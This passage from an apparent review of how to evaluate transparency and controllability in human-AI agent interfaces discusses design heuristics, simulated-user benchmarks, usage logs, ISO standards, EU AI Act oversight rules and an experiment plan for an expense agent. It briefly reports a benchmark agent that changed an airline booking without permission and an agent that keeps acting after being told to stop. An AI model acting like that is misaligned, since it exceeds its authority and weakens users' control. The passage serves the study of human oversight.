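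*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives a newer list of 14 heuristics that deals more directly with shared work. It groups them by what a human-machine team has to do. The heuristics overlap with the requirements of coactive design.

| Team function | What the interface should provide |
|---|---|
| Event detection | Signals that stand out and differ from one another; data arranged so that events form recognisable patterns |
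| Sensemaking | A display as complex and uncertain as the situation; current data beside past values and expectations |
| Adaptability | No more interruption than necessary; full control for people when they want it; ways to take a larger or smaller part in the work |
| Perspective-shifting | Overview and details together; easy movement between views |
| Coordination | An account of how the system works in general; reasons for the current decision; clear modes; predictable behaviour; signs that the system has misread the situation |

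The heuristic about taking a larger or smaller part in the work requires people to have both the controls and the time to do so. An employee who supervises six agents may be unable to take over any of them properly. An inspector who examines one agent without distractions could easily miss this problem.

The last heuristic in the table applies even when the system has not detected its error. If the expense agent reads a receipt in Danish kroner as Norwegian kroner and does not flag the entry as uncertain, the interface can still help the user notice the mistake by showing the receipt beside the entry.

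Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles and revised their list of heuristics after two trials. Eight practitioners used a draft to assess five designs. Another 13 each rated two technologies on every heuristic, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), and explained their scores. Jalaeian and colleagues say the trials improved the wording but the heuristics still need testing in practice. A score of 5 for predictable behaviour is an inspector's opinion, so finding out whether users can predict the agent requires asking them to make predictions.

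### Finding what limits an interface

An inspection may produce 30 faults without showing which one matters most. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, propose a way to narrow the search. Their model treats work as a control loop. Someone heating an oven reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the temperature they want and turns a dial, then reads the thermometer again. A thermostat does the same. When a person and an AI system share a task, they share a loop, and the model defines a quality for each of its three parts:

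- **Input adequacy:** together, the person and the system have enough information, and it is correct enough for the task.
- **Reference consonance:** neither one's goals and methods contradict the other's. They don't have to be identical. One may think in journey times and the other in arrival times.
- **Output operativity:** each can act in a way that helps the task.

A designer first identifies which quality is limiting the interface, mainly from the repairs users make themselves, then makes a change aimed at that quality and predicts what should improve. The table applies this method to the expense agent, using changes that Schrills and Franke suggest.

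| Quality that is low | What users might do | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Input adequacy | Keep adding facts, such as "two of us shared that taxi" | List what the agent knows, with fields to edit or add |
| Reference consonance | Keep overruling the same choice, such as the cheapest permitted rate | Show the agent's goals and let users change their weight |
| Output operativity | Ignore "Claim 7 may break policy" because it suggests no next step | Offer two to four clear options, with a preview and undo |

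The three qualities do not correspond one to one with compatibility, transparency and controllability. For example, the list of what the agent knows improves transparency because the employee can read it, and controllability because they can correct it.

The same action can also point to either of two problems. An employee who changes "dinner" to "client meeting" may be supplying a fact the agent lacked, or may disagree with how it classifies meals. To find out which, the designer could tell the agent about the client in the next few claims. If employees then stop making the correction, the problem was missing information.

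Schrills and Franke call the model a conceptual framework, not a fully validated theory. They leave open whether the three qualities are separate, whether they predict behaviour and how to measure them. They fit the model to existing findings, such as Wikipedia editors overruling and correcting AI moderation tools. This shows that the model can describe such behaviour afterwards, which is easier than predicting it, so for now the model is most useful as a source of ideas to test.

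### Asking users

Questionnaires measure how transparent and controllable an interface seems. Schrills and Franke collect items from existing scales, several of which would suit an agent:

| Topic | Item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "I am well informed how the system works" | An adapted trust scale |
| Transparency | "the agent shared relevant information with me" | A study of people playing the card game Hanabi with an AI |
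| Shared methods | "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions" | Human-Computer Trust scale |
| Control over explanations | "I could change the level of detail on demand" | System Causability Scale |

None of the items listed under output operativity covers whether the user could stop the agent or undo its work, so a designer would need to add some, such as "I could stop the agent before it did something I didn't want" and "Correcting the agent took too much effort".

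Developers of scales usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items. For k items whose answers have an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Five items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.83, which most researchers would accept. Three rewordings of one question might correlate at 0.9 and give an alpha of 0.96, although they cover less of the topic. So a high alpha does not prove that a scale measures transparency. Alpha also describes the whole scale, so a designer who borrows one item from the Human-Computer Trust scale cannot claim the scale's reliability for that item.

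People can also feel in control when they are not, as in Yan's experiment on permission rules. The high ratings that Li and Jiang collected for CoMAP do not show that the lesson plans were better. Pairing each rating with a factual question helps. After "I knew what the agent was doing", the designer could ask whether the agent had submitted the claim or only saved it. If employees agree with the statement but answer the question wrongly, there is a problem that the designer would miss with the rating alone.

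### Replacing the person with a model

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person. It lets a developer run hundreds of sessions overnight and change one thing about the simulated person while keeping the task and agent the same.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, use this to vary human participation in 397 tasks from retail, telecoms, airlines, coding, research and bargaining. They change three things:

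- **Agency level.** The scale runs from A1, where the agent works alone, through A3, an equal partnership, to A5, where the person drives the work.
- **Channel.** The person may answer questions before the agent acts (clarification), comment on its results (feedback), or approve and veto its actions (control).
- **Persona.** A simulated programmer might be a sparse-spoken novice, a detailed reviewer or someone in a great hurry.

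In one airline task, a customer wanted to move to the cheapest economy flights the next day. At A1, the agent kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without permission. At A3, it asked which cabin the customer wanted and asked for permission, and the task succeeded.

Moving from A1 to A3 raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models, all of them now old. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing. Some of the average gain was bound to occur because the customer in the service tasks has facts that the agent needs, so an agent that cannot ask starts with less information.

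More participation by the simulated user sometimes made results worse. On coding and research tasks, the researchers also tested a version of A4 in which the simulated user volunteered predetermined information at a fixed point. In this version, GPT-4.1 solved 27 tasks it had failed at A3 but failed 13 it had solved at A3. A model reviewed those 13 failures and classified seven as caused by information that came too early and six as caused by redundant or distracting information.

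The best channel depended on the problem. When a task had a hidden requirement, clarification alone let the agent complete 29% of the tasks it had failed by itself, compared with 17% for feedback alone. When several people's requirements conflicted, feedback did better, at 35% compared with 18% for clarification. In tasks with actions that needed authorisation, the safety rate was 100% with the control channel alone, 51% with clarification and 54% with feedback.

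A task counted as safe toward that 100% if every protected action had an approval before it, whether or not approving was wise. Anthropic's professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and by this measure those sessions would also have counted as safe. The result shows that the agent waited for permission, but it doesn't measure how well a real person would use the power to refuse.

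### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated customers are easier for an agent to serve than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as a simulated user. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, so the agent had less to find out.

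The researchers combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small trial, the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people had. Some features improved, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users sometimes make an agent look worse than it does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on retail tasks. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants from the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, or 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with those participants. Chance explains some of the gap on the tasks it had failed in every simulated run, because an agent with a 10%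 chance of success would fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

The same study found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with simulators could therefore miss that an interface serves some people worse than others.

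*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users in the benchmark behind both studies also cannot give up on their goal. This matters for controllability, which includes the effort of control, because an employee may abandon the expense agent after correcting the same receipt three times, while a simulated user will keep correcting it.

The direction of a result from simulated users seems more reliable than its size. Wu and colleagues reran 60 tasks with four different simulators. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 15.0% of the tasks alone and 26.7% to 40.0% with a simulated partner. Every simulator helped, but the largest gain was more than twice the smallest. Human reviewers had checked a sample of the benchmark's scenarios for realism, but not whether the simulated users behaved like people.

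*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison because it has both real and simulated sessions. In each session, a user and an agent edit the same travel plan, literature review or data analysis, and either can act without waiting for a turn. The real condition had 99 people and 150 sessions. Three researchers sorted the agents' failures into 26 types. The types that were common with people were mostly common with simulated users too (a rank correlation of 0.80), but the rates differed. Communication failures appeared in 65% of real sessions and 80% of simulated ones, while failures to recognise the limits of the available tools and resources appeared in 28% of real sessions and 13% of simulated ones.

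A simulator can suggest which failures to look for, but it is less reliable for predicting whether an agent will finish a job. Real users made sure every session produced a result, while the same agent delivered only 73.5% of travel plans with a simulated user and a limit of 30 steps.

In the real sessions, people also used their control over the shared work, making between 21% and 32% of their actions directly in it rather than only sending messages to the agent. In a further test with travel planners and data analysts, 70% preferred the version that let them step in at any time to the one that made them wait their turn. The sample was only 20 for each kind of task, but Shao and colleagues changed only the rules of interaction, not the agent.

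### Reading the logs of real use

Usage logs show what people do with a product outside of tests. The action log records what the agent did. Studying transparency and controllability also requires the software to record what the person did and what the screen showed at the time.

| Event to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Each approval prompt, with its text, the answer and the time taken | Whether people approve long requests almost instantly |
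| Each time someone opens a receipt, screenshot or log entry | Whether they looked at any evidence before accepting |
| Each pause, stop and takeover, and the agent's next action | How long the agent keeps going |
| Each correction, and the agent's later work on the same item | Whether the correction took effect |
| Each undo, and each later repair by hand | Which errors people found late |
| The agent's version, the permission mode and the number of agents running | Whether two periods are comparable |

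Simple counts from such a log can mislead. *HAS-Bench* reports a human intervention rate, the share of all steps that people take. With Claude Sonnet 4 at A3, simulated people took 93.7% of the steps in bargaining tasks and 10.9% in research tasks, yet the agent failed every task of both kinds. In bargaining tasks, changing the persona changed GPT-4.1's success rate by 63 points but the intervention rate by at most four.

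A low number of interruptions is especially hard to interpret. If employees interrupt the expense agent in 20 of 1,000 claims, the agent may be doing good work, the employees may trust it too much, or they may be tired of checking. The log alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right, because it does not record errors that nobody notices.

An audit can help show whether employees rarely interrupt the agent because it makes few errors or because they miss them. The employer picks 100 of the uninterrupted claims at random and has someone check them against the receipts. One wrong claim would suggest that the agent makes few errors, while twelve would mean that employees are letting many through. The timing of their answers may then suggest why. Tired employees should approve faster and refuse less often as the day goes on, then return to normal the next morning. Employees who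 trust the agent too much will probably check little from the start. Growing use of automatic approval is consistent with either explanation, but also with employees sensibly switching from checking each step to watching for trouble.

The success or failure recorded in a log needs checking too. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures by the benchmark's automatic check to be successful, and a third of those marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check compared the final database with one expected result, so it counted any other outcome as a failure, even an acceptable one.

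### What standards and the EU AI Act ask for

Two international standards define controllability, which these methods are meant to measure. ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, defines it as the property that lets a person or another external agent intervene in how the system works. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, defines user controllability as the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and promptly. A stop button that takes a minute to work might satisfy the first definition but not the second. Neither definition covers how much effort an intervention takes.

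ISO/IEC 25059 defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned. Good documentation could largely meet that definition, even if an employee could not find out what the agent was doing at a given moment.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about interfaces. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it would probably not cover the expense agent. Providers must design such a system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

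- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Under the Act's original text, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can check the date for their product in the current consolidated text.

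### A worked plan: text stream or screen replay

De Masi suggests an experiment in which people oversee the same agent task through "a transparent text stream versus an opaque GUI replay". It would measure how well their trust matches the agent's reliability, how accurately they intervene and how the task turns out. As described, the comparison changes both the format and its transparency, so better results with the text stream could be due to either.

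Three smaller comparisons would separate them. The expense agent suits these comparisons because it can fill in the form by typing commands or by clicking, and people who don't work in software can judge its work.

| Property | First version | Second version | What stays the same | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational compatibility | Text stream | Screen replay | Information and controls | Time to find a given fact; share of claims the agent completes |
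| Transparency | Actions only | Actions with plan, reasons and uncertainties | Format and controls | Share of next steps predicted |
| Controllability | Stop button only | Stop, edit a step, and undo | Format and information | Time to stop; share of corrections that take effect |

**Compatibility.** A text stream and a screen replay never contain exactly the same information, so the researcher can list the 20 facts needed to answer the questions, such as the date on the hotel receipt, and make sure that both versions show them. Participants then look for each fact, and the researcher records their time and errors. This tests how well each format suits people. To test how well each suits the agent, the researcher has it complete 100 claims by command and the same 100 through the screen, with nobody watching.

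**Transparency.** The recording pauses before 12 steps, and participants choose the agent's next step from four options, so guessing would give a score of 25%. Participants could copy the answer from a plan that reads "next: enter the hotel bill", so half of the pauses should come where the plan does not determine the next step, such as just before a receipt that the agent cannot read. Participants should also say what the agent has already done, because people can predict the next step without having noticed the last one.

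Each participant sees both versions, with different claims in each and the order varied between participants. If the fuller display raises correct predictions from 60% to 70%, and each version has 12 questions, chance alone would give each person's difference in score between versions a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If real differences between people raise that to 25 points, the study needs about 50 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

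Testing controllability requires a live agent, working with imaginary money, because a recording cannot respond to the employee. During the task, the employee receives a message from the finance office that reads, "Do not submit this claim." The test measures the time from this message to the agent's last action, because the agent may keep acting after the employee clicks to stop it. If the employee clicks after three seconds and the agent continues for another six, the recorded time is nine seconds.

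Everyone then makes the same four corrections, such as recording a taxi under travel instead of meals, because people with more controls might attempt harder corrections if they chose their own. A correction counts only if the agent applies it and leaves the other entries unchanged. If 50 people make 200 corrections, and the agent applies 150 but wrongly changes another entry in 20 of those, the share that takes effect is 65%. The researcher should also record how many minutes each correction takes, since people with only a stop button may succeed by starting again.

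Some runs should contain deliberate errors, to test whether people intervene in the right places. Having people rate their confidence after each run, and comparing those ratings with whether the run was correct, would address De Masi's question about trust.

The transparency and control comparisons should use both text and replay, and include accounts staff as well as programmers. If the two formats work equally well when they contain the same facts, and reasons help in both, then the terminal's advantage comes from the information it discloses, which a graphical interface can also show. If text works better only for programmers, familiarity is the likelier explanation. If it also works better for accounts staff, that would be the first support from outside software for De Masi's case for text.
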